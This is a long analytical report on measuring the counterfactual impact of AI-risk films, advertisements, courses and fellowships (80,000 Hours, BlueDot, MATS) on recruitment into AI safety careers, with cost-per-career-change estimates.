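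Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey tried to reduce the problem by measuring importance in four ways. Respondents first listed, without prompting, the influences that most explained why they expected to do more good than siblings or classmates with a similar start in life, and picked their top four. The first two measures were how often each influence appeared in a top four and the share of respondents who listed it at all. For the third, respondents rated how much each of 34 organisations, works and groups, which Open Philanthropy had chosen in advance, had helped or hindered them. Rose gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance. For the fourth, respondents chose the three items on that list that had helped them most.

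The results depended on whether respondents saw the list. Local EA groups came first, or level with 80,000 Hours, when respondents answered from memory, but fourth or seventh when they saw the list. Open Philanthropy, which could see who had given which answers, came 13th or 15th from memory, but first or second when respondents saw the list. Rose also checked 50 respondents closely and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves by choosing a source outside their top four over one they had put in it.

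Rose suspects that people who see an organisation's name sometimes answer based on whether they like it, but adds that a list can also remind them of something important. Because no measure is clearly best, Rose recommends weighting all four equally. That is sensible for deciding who gets credit, but none of the four subtracts what would have happened anyway, so averaging them doesn't help estimate q.

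### Shared credit and prior inclination

Rose faced the question of whether people would have come anyway when deciding how to classify those whose friends had recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Rose credited the novel rather than the friend, on the intuition that anyone could have recommended it but no other book could have taken its place. In a footnote, Rose said this distinction might be "ill-advised and inconsistent", since Rose wasn't otherwise trying to measure who was replaceable in the survey.

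The intuition may also be wrong about particular people. A student with five friends who love the novel will probably hear of it from one of them, but a student with only one such friend might never hear of it otherwise. In the second case, the friend mattered as much as the book. If the student would not have entered the field without both, each has a counterfactual effect of one career, and a funder who adds the effects together will count two recruits instead of one. If either would have been enough, removing just one changes nothing, so the same method gives both zero credit.

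In the 2020 survey, 13 of the 217 respondents described finding two sources separately, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and only later discovering that they were connected. Rose thinks the real number is much higher, because respondents weren't asked about it. Losing one of the two sources might only have changed when these people got involved.

People's existing inclinations are harder to separate from outside influence, because someone who already wants to prevent disasters is more likely both to read a book about them and to change jobs. Of the 867 entries in the respondents' top fours, Rose could assign only about 38% to a specific person, organisation, work or group. The rest included "naturally open-minded mindset" and "my mom". Between 45% and 50% of all entries had a clear connection to effective altruism or related ideas, so about half of what these people thought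 had made them useful came from elsewhere.

Timing can mislead in a similar way. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* followed people who attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches clear thinking. A year later, they felt less stuck in life and more satisfied with their work. Keys warns that people may have come at an unusually low point and would have recovered without the workshop. The same could be true of someone who searches for career advice in the month they decide to quit their job.

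Before-and-after comparisons can even get the direction of an effect wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of Scared Straight, an American programme meant to deter children from crime. Offending fell among the children who took part, but it fell faster among those who didn't, so the programme made things worse.

### Studies with a comparison group

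The most reliable way to estimate q is to offer something to people at random and compare them with those who didn't get the offer. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, did this for two of its services, a careers call and an online course of about nine weeks. It turned away a random half of the 134 applicants for the call and of the 321 applicants for the course. Six months after they applied, it asked both those it had accepted and those it had turned away what had changed.

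Compared with the control group, the share of people who said they had found a role in which they could help animals was about 10 percentage points higher among those offered a call. The share who had made small changes to their long-term career plans was about 20 points higher among those offered the course than in the control group. But people in the control group were less likely to answer the second survey, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant.

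Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn, which works even for people who ignore surveys. It found the results promising, but it checked only 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, too soon for most of them to have changed jobs. Before it had the final results, it said it wouldn't refuse half its applicants again. Its trials are better evidence about targeted recruitment than about media, because everyone in them had already sought career help.

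A cheaper method is to compare people who just got in with people who just missed. Leaf tried this with its 2023 summer residential programme, which 755 teenagers applied to. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* calls the results after three months "disappointing". There were some positive changes, but too few to justify the cost, and Leaf stopped giving priority to residential programmes. In its online programmes, which had no such comparison, most participants reported changes to their career plans. These were different programmes, but teenagers often change their plans, and without a comparison group we can't tell which changes the programme caused.

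Leaf also collects a rough indicator of q when people join. In a later intake, half of the finalists reported no contact in the previous three months with 80,000 Hours, the blog Astral Codex Ten, Non-Trivial or effective altruism. Leaf found that only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours with sources like these. This suggests that most weren't already on their way into the movement, but they might still have found it at university, at about the age when the typical respondent to the 2020 survey did.

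Organisations dislike control groups because they have to refuse people they want. CFAR ran a small randomised trial in 2012, but left a control group out of its next study because CFAR would have had to keep willing participants away for a year. J-PAL's *Randomization's capacity for flexibility* describes how Pursuit, a selective training programme, planned to limit this problem by recruiting more widely, keeping its entry standard, and assigning only a third of the people in the study to the comparison group. AI safety fellowships that reject nearly everyone could draw lots among the applicants closest to the cut-off without recruiting more people.

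People don't apply to watch a film, but its makers can randomise who hears about it. Suppose 80,000 Hours announced its next film to a random half of its 500,000 newsletter subscribers, and 5,000 more people in that half watched it. If one in a thousand of those extra viewers eventually took a safety job, the film would add five workers, too few to detect if a hundred people in each half would have entered the field anyway. If one in fifty applied for a course, there would be 100 extra applicants. If 500 people in each half would have applied anyway, that increase would be about three times the difference typically produced by chance. Such a trial could therefore measure the film's effect on course applications, but probably not on the number of people who take safety jobs. It would also cover only people who already know 80,000 Hours. Testing the film's effect on others would require advertising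 it in randomly chosen cities.

Staggered releases could help show whether a film adds applicants or only changes when people apply. A producer who dubs a film into ten languages could release one version a month, in random order, and compare course applications from countries where the dub is out with those from countries where it isn't yet. If applications jumped and then fell below their usual level, the film would mostly have made people apply sooner than they otherwise would have. Some people in countries without the dub would watch the English version, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

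Books are easier to test because someone has to send each copy. Whittington, Low and Allis report on a New Zealand giveaway of 250 copies of *Doing Good Better* that got 80 responses to a follow-up survey. They say their method wasn't robust enough for firm conclusions, and it had no control group. Many recipients hadn't read the book when the survey arrived, and one organiser noticed that the survey reminded them to read it, so the survey was changing the result. A lottery among people who ask for a copy would provide a control group. The analysis should include everyone who won a copy, whether or not they read it, because the keenest winners are the most likely to read it. In Gaule's randomised trial of advanced training for mathematics olympiad students, many students likewise didn't keep up with the course.

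One large book giveaway has already reached people whom both sides would like to recruit. Samin (2025) reports in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that 1,500 winners of science and mathematics olympiads received printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and some may also have got *The Precipice* or Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. More than 60 have medals from the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. A follow-up could compare their careers with those of students who narrowly missed a prize and got no book. Winning may itself affect careers, but comparing winners with near-winners from the years before the giveaway would give a rough estimate of that effect. Samin has contact details for all 1,500, and wrote in January 2025 that neither he nor anyone else in the Russian-speaking EA community had time to use them.

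## What views and advertisements yield

Makers of AI risk media rarely run trials. They rely mostly on platform counts of views, minutes watched and clicks, and on sign-up forms. These data cover only the first part of Dunja's path, from watching the film to applying for a BlueDot course.

### The viewer-minute measure

Abramovitch and Austin wanted a unit that would let donors compare AI safety projects, much as GiveWell compares health charities. They started with YouTube because its numbers were the easiest to collect. Austin, whose surname is Chen, helps run the funding site Manifund, and Abramovitch gives out grants through it. AI safety videos are among the site's most popular projects, and Austin was thinking of supporting more of them, so the two had some stake in the answer. In full, the formula behind their ranking is:

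quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. A script collected the views and length of every video on a channel. When a creator sent no data, Abramovitch assumed the average viewer watches 33% of a video. At that rate, a 30-minute video with 100,000 views comes to about a million viewer-minutes.

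The next three terms are ratings:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world. Most channels should score between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting of just the US president might score a billion.
- **Fidelity** compares a minute of the video with a minute of an average Rob Miles video. An evaluator who would swap four minutes of the video for one minute of Miles gives it 1/4.
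- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the evaluator wants said. Someone who most wants to tell people to move into AI safety careers, and likes the message "pause AI" half as much, gives a video about a pause 0.5. A video in favour of building AI as fast as possible might get −1.

The formula counts unpaid work as a cost, at its market value, and subtracts any income from advertising and sponsors. The podcast *Cognitive Revolution* had costs of about $750,000 and income of $500,000, so the formula divides by $250,000, which triples the podcast's score. A channel that broke even would have an infinite score. Abramovitch admits that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas. Subtracting income makes sense for a donor, who only has to cover the shortfall, but it hides how much money and time a channel uses to hold its audience.

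### One channel worked through

Abramovitch found that Miles had received about $300,000 over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund. At that rate of $100,000 a year, he estimated that Miles's roughly ten years of making videos had cost $1 million. The script estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or 31.6 per dollar. Miles's audience got a rating of 12. His fidelity is 1 because his videos are the reference, and his alignment seems to have been about 1. The result is 31.6 × 12, or about 380 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

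Miles then corrected the inputs in the comments on the EA Forum version of the post, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. YouTube had recorded 46.4 million minutes of viewing on his channel. He estimated another 97.3 million for his appearances on Computerphile, which the script had left out. He also thought his total funding was only about $300,000, a figure he got from an AI research tool. The table applies these corrections one at a time.

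| Inputs for Rob Miles | Minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | After ratings (× 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's first estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 380 |
| YouTube's count for his channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 560 |
| With Computerphile added | 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 | 1,720 |
| With grants as the only cost | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,750 |

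The last row is 15 times the first, although the ratings are the same. The last row is probably too generous. Austin replied that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up, and Computerphile presumably had costs of its own. But another commenter pointed out that Miles had spent some of his grants on other projects. The third row looks the most reasonable, and even that is more than four times the published estimate.

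Other channels had errors of similar size. The entry for the podcast of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, used 17 million views. Michaël Trazzi pointed out that this was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel, and that the podcast had about a million. He reported 4.15 million minutes for his own TikTok clips. If they cost $26,000, as Abramovitch thought, that is 160 minutes per dollar before ratings, compared with 18 in the ranking.

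### The ranking

In the ranking as first published in September 2025, AI Species and *Cognitive Revolution*, which both earn money from their videos, were among the best. AI in Context also ranked well, although its film cost over $100,000, compared with $10,000 to $20,000 per video for other channels. Rational Animations ranked eighth with or without the ratings, mainly because it had spent about $4.4 million. *Doom Debates* ranked third from the bottom.

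The table gives Michael Dickens's two re-rankings in full. Both leave out the ratings, and the right-hand column uses the geometric mean of views and minutes per dollar.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank when minutes count too |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 5 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 2 |
| FLI podcast | 35 | 3 |
| *Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 4 |
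| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | 7 | 8 |
| *The Inside View* | 7 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 |
| *Doom Debates* | 1 | 10 |

With a million views instead of 17 million, the FLI podcast would get about 2 views per dollar and drop to ninth in the middle column. AI in Context and AI Species rank near the top in every version, but AI in Context ranked there because of a single film.

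Abramovitch estimates that good channels yield 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He estimates that paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, while promoting existing videos on YouTube or running a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8. The real gap is smaller, because only the figure for channels includes the ratings. Before ratings, his first estimate for Miles was 32 minutes per dollar, about three times the result of paying people to watch.

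Some work outside the ranking compares well on unweighted minutes. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory calculates 254 minutes per dollar for its newspaper and magazine articles, using reading times of one to two minutes and uncertain circulation figures of his own. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute fictional film by Suzy Shepherd, had 507,000 views. If people watched a third of it on average and it cost $20,000, the amount of the prize it won, it achieved 228 minutes per dollar. Trazzi believes it cost less.

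### Objections to the measure

Dunja adds 34 minutes to the film's total viewing time, the same as someone who falls asleep while it plays. One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a health charity hands out, when donors care about how many malaria cases the nets prevent.

Trazzi makes the same objection in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, citing Abramovitch's own statement that donors are really trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government. Trazzi therefore proposes multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. By that measure, he would rank Siliconversations, the channel behind the 2,000 emails, first. The original ranking didn't include the channel.

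Abramovitch replies that minutes are an imperfect proxy for engagement and that later analyses should go deeper. Trazzi concedes that counting actions may also be short-sighted, because a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. Even so, a funder would probably learn more about recruitment by counting applications for courses or jobs than by counting minutes.

The ratings drew as many complaints as the minutes. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined rating of 0.2 and his TikTok clips 0.1. Trazzi's own ratings were 2.7 and 1, which would multiply his scores by ten or more. Neel Nanda agreed that 0.2 was unreasonable for the YouTube channel but thought 0.1 might be right for TikTok. Abramovitch replied that the ratings are supposed to vary and invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own.

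He and Austin had considered a more objective way to rate audiences, using viewers' income relative to the world average, which would give the average American about 7. They decided against it partly because it would rank a property developer in Miami above a poor computer science student at MIT, and they would rather reach the student. That reason is sensible, but their decision leaves the audience rating to the evaluator's judgement.

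None of the three ratings directly measures whether a video is true. A viewer of the *AI 2027* film complained that it didn't make clear how far the scenario depends on its authors' guesses. An evaluator who liked the film's message could still give it full marks for alignment.

The host of *Doom Debates* objected that the measure penalises young channels, whose value lies mostly in their potential to grow. Abramovitch replied that every creator could make a case for future growth, so past results are the fairest basis. But he accepts that funders should care about what the next dollar buys, while his figures average everything a channel has spent.

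### What AI in Context's films cost

AI in Context's second film suggests how much the return on new spending can differ from the return on past spending. The film came out in October 2025 and is about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself MechaHitler. A few weeks before its release, Chana Messinger warned that a new channel with one hit should expect "a lot of regression to the mean". Her figures from December 2025 support her prediction.

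| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The second film cost slightly more than the first, and people watched it for less than a third as many hours. Dividing its total cost by its hours gives $0.42 per hour rather than Messinger's $0.39. The difference may come from rounding or from the date of the count. The two films together cost about $0.18 per hour watched.

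The totals depend on how staff time is valued. Messinger's figures imply about $245 an hour for the roughly 450 hours that went into the first film. Aric Floyd had earlier told Abramovitch that the same film cost $126,000, with a lower figure for staff time. Neither total appears to include the cost of building the newsletter that supplied many of the first viewers.

Dividing the cost per hour by Messinger's range for the value of watching, 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour on the website, gives the price of the equivalent of one website hour:

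| Value of a watch hour | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of a website hour | $0.11 × 3 = $0.33 | $0.39 × 3 = $1.17 |
| 1/300 of a website hour | $0.11 × 300 = $33 | $0.39 × 300 = $117 |

Messinger says that even at 1/300 the cost is towards the low end for programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile, but she doesn't give the other programmes' costs. For a rough comparison, 80,000 Hours spent $10.4 million in 2024 and counted 579,000 engagement hours, or about $18 an hour. That overstates the price of an hour of content, because the spending also covered advising, the job board and other services. By comparison, the *AI 2027* film looks cheap at 1/3 and expensive at 1/300. The film's cost is known fairly well, so nearly all the uncertainty is about how much an hour of watching is worth.

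Better data on the viewers would narrow the range, but Messinger's team also lacked good data on whether the films changed what people did. Her closest figure to a response rate is subscriptions, about one for every 45 views of the first film, but subscribing takes only one click. In January 2026 she hoped to have clarity on a final measure within a quarter or two.

80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, published before the career guide came out in May 2026, reports over three million views for the second film but gives no figures for what viewers went on to do. No such figures seem to have appeared since. The update also announces a third film, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

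### The advertisements that 80,000 Hours cut back

The most important negative result comes from the paid marketing that 80,000 Hours cut back in 2025. Between the start of 2023 and mid-2025, the organisation spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and on paying YouTubers to recommend it. The campaigns reached hundreds of millions of people, and on average their results met or exceeded the organisation's expectations. But 80,000 Hours concluded in an internal analysis that promising users were costing too much, and decided to reduce its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

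This disappointing result deserves more trust than most of the favourable figures, because an organisation has little reason to invent bad news about its own spending. It also shows that a campaign can do well on easily counted measures and still fail to find the people it was meant to find. The organisation's statistics for these years are consistent with that.

| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
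| Newsletter subscribers at year end | 279,037 | 562,535 | +102% |
| Website visits | 4.6 million | 6.6 million | +44% |
| Hours spent on the website | 119,649 | 157,239 | +31% |
| Applications for careers advice | 5,663 | 9,444 | +67% |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,317 | −7% |

The audience doubled by one measure and applications rose by two-thirds, but the number of calls fell slightly. 80,000 Hours held 25 calls per 100 applications in 2022 and 14 in 2024. The newer applicants may have been weaker, or the organisation may just have had too few advisers, since it describes staffing as the main limit on the service.

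80,000 Hours published its conclusion but not the analysis behind it. Its review omits how it identified promising users, what each one cost, what price would have been acceptable, and whether sponsored YouTubers did better than social media advertisements. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the campaigns missed the target narrowly or by a factor of ten, and another organisation with a lower target might reasonably have continued them.

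The result also doesn't show that films fail in the same way, because people choose to watch a film, while an advertisement interrupts them. 80,000 Hours published no comparable evidence that the videos it turned to instead would bring in promising users more cheaply. The *AI 2027* film came out after the analysis.

After the cut, newsletter growth slowed and website visits fell, which 80,000 Hours attributes mainly to the reduced marketing. The update doesn't cover whether the number of promising users also fell, which would be a useful test of the 2025 finding. The organisation hasn't given up on advertising, and its paid marketing and design team has since hired an outreach coordinator.

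### What BlueDot paid for an applicant

BlueDot Impact has published the kind of prices that 80,000 Hours did not. They date from 2024 and cover one course, so they are more useful for their pattern than as a guide to current costs. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) gives the results for five platforms. Blind is a discussion site for employees of technology companies, and DEV Community is one for programmers. The last column is calculated from the others.

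| Platform | Cost per click | Cost per application | Cost per accepted application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 | 45 |
| Twitter | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 | 680 |
| Blind | £0.58 | £804.89 | None accepted | 1,400 |
| Reddit | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | None accepted | 9,300 |
| DEV Community | £9.73 | No applications | None accepted | – |

Reddit had the lowest cost per click but the highest cost per application. Choosing platforms by cost per click would have put the money into Reddit and brought in almost no applicants. Video channels that get many views per dollar could have the same problem. In its original analysis of the campaign, BlueDot Impact suspected that poor wording caused the Reddit result, but acknowledged that the site's users might seldom apply however good the wording was.

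Very few of the people who saw an advertisement ended up on the course. Judging by advertising prices, BlueDot showed its LinkedIn advertisements about 30,000 times for each accepted applicant, and its Twitter advertisements about a million times. Fewer people than that saw them, because one person can see the same advertisement repeatedly.

The platforms' own records of who applied were unreliable. LinkedIn left out users in the European Economic Area, and Twitter's tracking didn't work. BlueDot Impact combined its own link tracking with applicants' answers about where they had heard of the course, and those answers have the memory problems described earlier. BlueDot also split credit between sources, so someone who clicked a LinkedIn advertisement but had first heard of the course from a friend counted as 0.7 of an applicant for LinkedIn.

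BlueDot says LinkedIn applicants were slightly better and more likely to be accepted. But the published prices imply that BlueDot accepted about 33% of applicants from LinkedIn and 40% from Twitter. The split credit or small numbers might explain the mismatch, but the evidence that applicants from LinkedIn are better is weak.

BlueDot's advertisements also reached people already working on AI safety, who told BlueDot they had seen them on Twitter and Reddit. BlueDot took this as a sign that it was targeting the right sort of person, but admitted that it had no need to recruit these people. It also found that machine-learning and software professionals cost at least twice as much to reach as people in the biosciences, probably because more advertisers compete for them. Students were much cheaper to reach, but BlueDot had stopped advertising to them because they tended to be weaker participants.

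Advertising was a minor source of participants, even as it improved. Jones (2024) reports in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that most people in the March 2024 round came through referrals and that paid advertisements did quite poorly. BlueDot Impact received over 1,100 applications for the August 2024 AI governance course, and about 15% of the people it accepted came through paid marketing.

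BlueDot's recruitment costs give a rough standard for judging a film. BlueDot paid about $300, at the exchange rate of the time, for each accepted applicant from LinkedIn. To match that, the *AI 2027* film, which cost $160,000, would have had to produce about 530 accepted applicants, or one for every 17,000 views. A film has other aims, so it could be worth making even if it produced fewer. The film's description links to BlueDot's website, so a tracked link and a question on the application form would be enough for a first estimate of how many accepted applicants it produced.

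## How many course and fellowship participants reach safety jobs

BlueDot Impact claims that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, but doesn't define an impactful role on the page where it makes the claim. The page also doesn't give the number of graduates who answered, the courses they took, or any comparison with similar people who didn't take a course. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), which lists its blog posts up to early June, includes career stories such as "Quitting FinTech for AI Safety", but no title that suggests an analysis of outcomes.

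A rough check suggests the definition is broad. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, so if the 25% applied to all of them, over 2,500 would have landed impactful roles. But only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well, according to the same page. Either BlueDot has supplied most of the field, or the 25% includes other outcomes, such as biosecurity jobs, short fellowships and new posts for people who already worked on AI safety. The figure may also cover only recent or especially committed graduates.

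### BlueDot's 2022 cohort

BlueDot Impact has published much more detail about how it calculated an older figure. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* is the source of the claim that 37% of one cohort went on to work on AI safety. The course received 450 applications and made 342 offers. From application forms and CVs, staff judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, they surveyed alumni and searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of such work. They found 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time, which is 36% of 342.

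Looking people up also covers those who ignore surveys. But staff had to judge from a profile whether someone's work was motivated by safety, and they had an interest in the answer. The 342 are people who received an offer, and BlueDot admits that in 2022 it did not know who attended each session, so some of the 123 may have done very little of the course.

The 36% also includes 18 people who already worked on AI safety at the start. Of the other 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so, while 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot believes that most of those 20 would not be working on AI safety without the course, though its conclusion counts all 20. So by BlueDot's own estimate, it added 11 to 20 people to the field, or 3% to 6% of those it accepted.

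BlueDot claims that the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them, but it doesn't say how much sooner. Some of the 85 might never have carried out their plans without the course, in which case 20 is too low. But the field was growing, and some of the 20 might have heard of AI safety from somebody else by 2024.

BlueDot turned down 108 of the 450 applications, and staff could have looked up those people in the same way as a comparison group. They would presumably have been weaker candidates on average, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect. But if 25% of them had also ended up in AI safety, the 36% would look much less impressive.

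### Getting into MATS

Dunja's next step was MATS, which rejected her the first time. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis hosted outside the organisation's own website, gives figures for the summer 2026 fellowship:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage, where they applied to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
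| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Kidd, who co-leads MATS, had earlier put the acceptance rate at about 15%. If both figures count applicants the same way, getting in has become much harder.

People can apply more than once, so their chance of ever getting in is higher than 5.7%. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the summer applicants had applied before. Someone with a 5.7% chance each time would have a 16% chance over three attempts, and returning applicants do better than first-timers. Multiplying the share of viewers who apply by 5.7% would therefore miss people like Dunja, who got in on her second attempt.

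### What MATS alumni do afterwards

The latest MATS survey with a published response rate is from 2024. MATS contacted alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control (ways of limiting the damage an untrustworthy AI system could do), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The usually quoted figure of 78% combines these two groups.

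Whether 78% is the right figure depends on what counts as a career. Independent researchers may be living on a grant, savings or a partner's salary, and the survey results don't separate these. Only the 49% clearly had a position, and some of those were internships. One respondent had spent years applying for any AI safety job that fitted their constraints. Another was a postdoctoral researcher in a different subject who thought about alignment in their spare time.

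The people who didn't reply matter even more. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 didn't answer. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 did, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field probably have less reason to answer its surveys, so the true share is more likely to be below 78% than above it.

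MATS now has 527 alumni and says that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 are working in AI safety or security. It gives no method or response rate. Leaving out recent graduates is sensible because most fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and anyone still on one would count as working in AI safety even though MATS was still paying them. But in January 2026 MATS also gave a figure of approximately 80% for its alumni in general. The shares could match by coincidence, or MATS may have been imprecise about which alumni the figure covers.

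A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, doesn't help much. Its 123 respondents chose to take part, and the results don't include a response rate. MATS (2026) warns against reading it as unbiased and recommends treating it as an upper bound. The MATS summary of the results is also inconsistent. Its table gives between 83% and 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the text below gives 50% to 80% or more. For one cohort, the table gives 94% at a safety organisation and 100% at a company developing the most advanced AI, so the two categories must overlap. Some safety staff at those companies may have been counted in both.

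Figures from soon after a fellowship are less encouraging. MATS reports that 61% of fellows in an extension that followed a 2024 cohort were working full-time on AI safety within five months of the programme. A third were doing independent research and 22% were studying for a doctorate. Only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found employment by December 2024. These fellows had passed competitive selection for both the fellowship and the extension, so newcomers who have only taken a course will probably find the search harder.

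*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, the one attempt to compare fellowships, came from outside MATS. It covered more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and found that around 80% of alumni were still in AI safety. The author calls this preliminary and told a reader that the analysis used no formal definition of AI safety work. The profiles included current participants, who are in AI safety by definition. More than 10% of the fellows had gone on to another fellowship, so for some people the next step was another temporary position.

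These figures don't measure how many fellows MATS brought into the field. The alumni results don't include the share who were already doing safety work when they arrived, and Kidd mentions that some had previous experience in safety research. The natural comparison group is the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list, who were ranked by mentors but received no offer. MATS could compare their jobs in 2028 with those of the 126.

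### 80,000 Hours' advice, job board and searches

80,000 Hours reports on several services that people may use on the way to a job. In 2024, its website had 6.6 million visits, and its advisers received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found opportunities through its job board that year. These numbers don't form a single sequence from visits to jobs, because people don't use the services in that order.

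The first number counts visits, so someone who checks the website every week adds 52 a year. The next two concern a service that many visitors never want. Some of the 142 people may have opened the job board from a friend's link without speaking to an adviser or reading an article. Dividing 6.6 million by 142 gives one known opportunity for every 46,500 visits, but this ratio doesn't estimate a person's chance of getting a job. Someone who had a call in 2024 may not change jobs until 2026, in which case the 2024 figures would include the call but not the job change.

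"Opportunities" also covers more than jobs. It includes volunteer projects and grants, and the board listed roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change as well as AI safety. The review gives no employment figure for the people who had advising calls. Soon after their free calls, they rated them 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness, but this is weak evidence of how their careers developed.

80,000 Hours later surveyed 91 employers about its job board and learned of around 181 more placements. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, people from the job board made up about a fifth of the top candidates. These placements support 80,000 Hours' belief that its earlier counts were too low. But 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many began in 2024, so they can't simply be added to the 142.

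80,000 Hours also counts fellowships, including MATS, as placements. If Dunja had found the MATS advertisement on the job board, 80,000 Hours would count her as a placement when she joined, BlueDot would count her as a graduate with an impactful role, and MATS would later count her among its alumni working in AI safety. Each report would be truthful, but a funder who added the figures together would count her three times.

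The closest thing to a counterfactual figure comes from 80,000 Hours, which sends employers lists of candidates. It has carried out 491 searches since 2023 and knows of 24 placements in which the search made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. A similar figure for its job board would be useful, because many people who found a vacancy there would otherwise have seen it on LinkedIn or the employer's website.

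### A hypothetical calculation from views to jobs

The share of a film's viewers who change career because of it is unknown, so any calculation that starts with views has to assume a rate. The *AI 2027* film had 8.9 million views by December 2025 and cost about $160,000 with staff time. Suppose that one view in 100,000 leads to a career change that would not otherwise have happened. The film would then account for 89 career changes:

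8,900,000 ÷ 100,000 = 89, and $160,000 ÷ 89 = about $1,800 each

If the rate were one in a million, there would be about 9 career changes at about $18,000 each. Both rates are invented. The film's published figures don't rule out a rate of one in ten million, which would mean about one career change for the whole $160,000.

No course or fellowship discussed here has published a cost per career change either, but some have published enough information to calculate one. BlueDot's 2022 course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 students ($188,000 at $1.25 to the pound). For the summer 2026 fellowship, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget.

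| Route | People counted | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* film at one view in 100,000 (hypothetical) | 89 | $1,800 |
| *AI 2027* film at one view in a million (hypothetical) | 9 | $18,000 |
| BlueDot 2022, everyone who moved into safety work | 105 | $1,800 |
| BlueDot 2022, only those with no earlier plan to do so | 20 | $9,400 |
| MATS summer 2026, if 80% of fellows later work in safety | 101 | $34,000 |

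The film's cost per person at its better rate matches the course's, but the two figures cover different groups. The film's 89 are assumed to be people who would not have come to AI safety otherwise, while most of the course's 105 already wanted to work on it. The row with 20 people is a fairer comparison. To match its $9,400 per person, the film would need 17 career changes, or one for every 520,000 views.

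The MATS row isn't really comparable with the others. It leaves out housing, meals, travel, staff and the extension, which on the terms for autumn 2026 would add at least $94,000 for each fellow who stayed six months. It also counts everyone who works in safety afterwards, including those who already worked in it before the fellowship. However, a fellowship pays for research as well as recruitment, so some of the money would be well spent even if every fellow would have entered the field anyway.

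Funders already pay more for one career change than the cost shown in most rows of the table. BlueDot now offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave their jobs to work in the field. Even the smallest grant is more than the film's cost per career change at a rate of one in a million. If the people were equally good, the film would be worth paying for at that rate.

The table still understates the cost of each career change, because most viewers who change career need training that somebody else pays for. Suppose that all 89 people took a course like BlueDot's 2022 one. Its results imply that between 6% and 31% of the people the film sent would change career, depending on whether one counts the 20 or the 105, so the film would have to send between 290 and 1,520 people who were good enough to be accepted. The course would cost another $160,000 to $840,000, which raises the cost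 of each career change from $1,800 to between $3,600 and $11,200. If the 89 then needed a fellowship too, the film would be a small part of the total cost.

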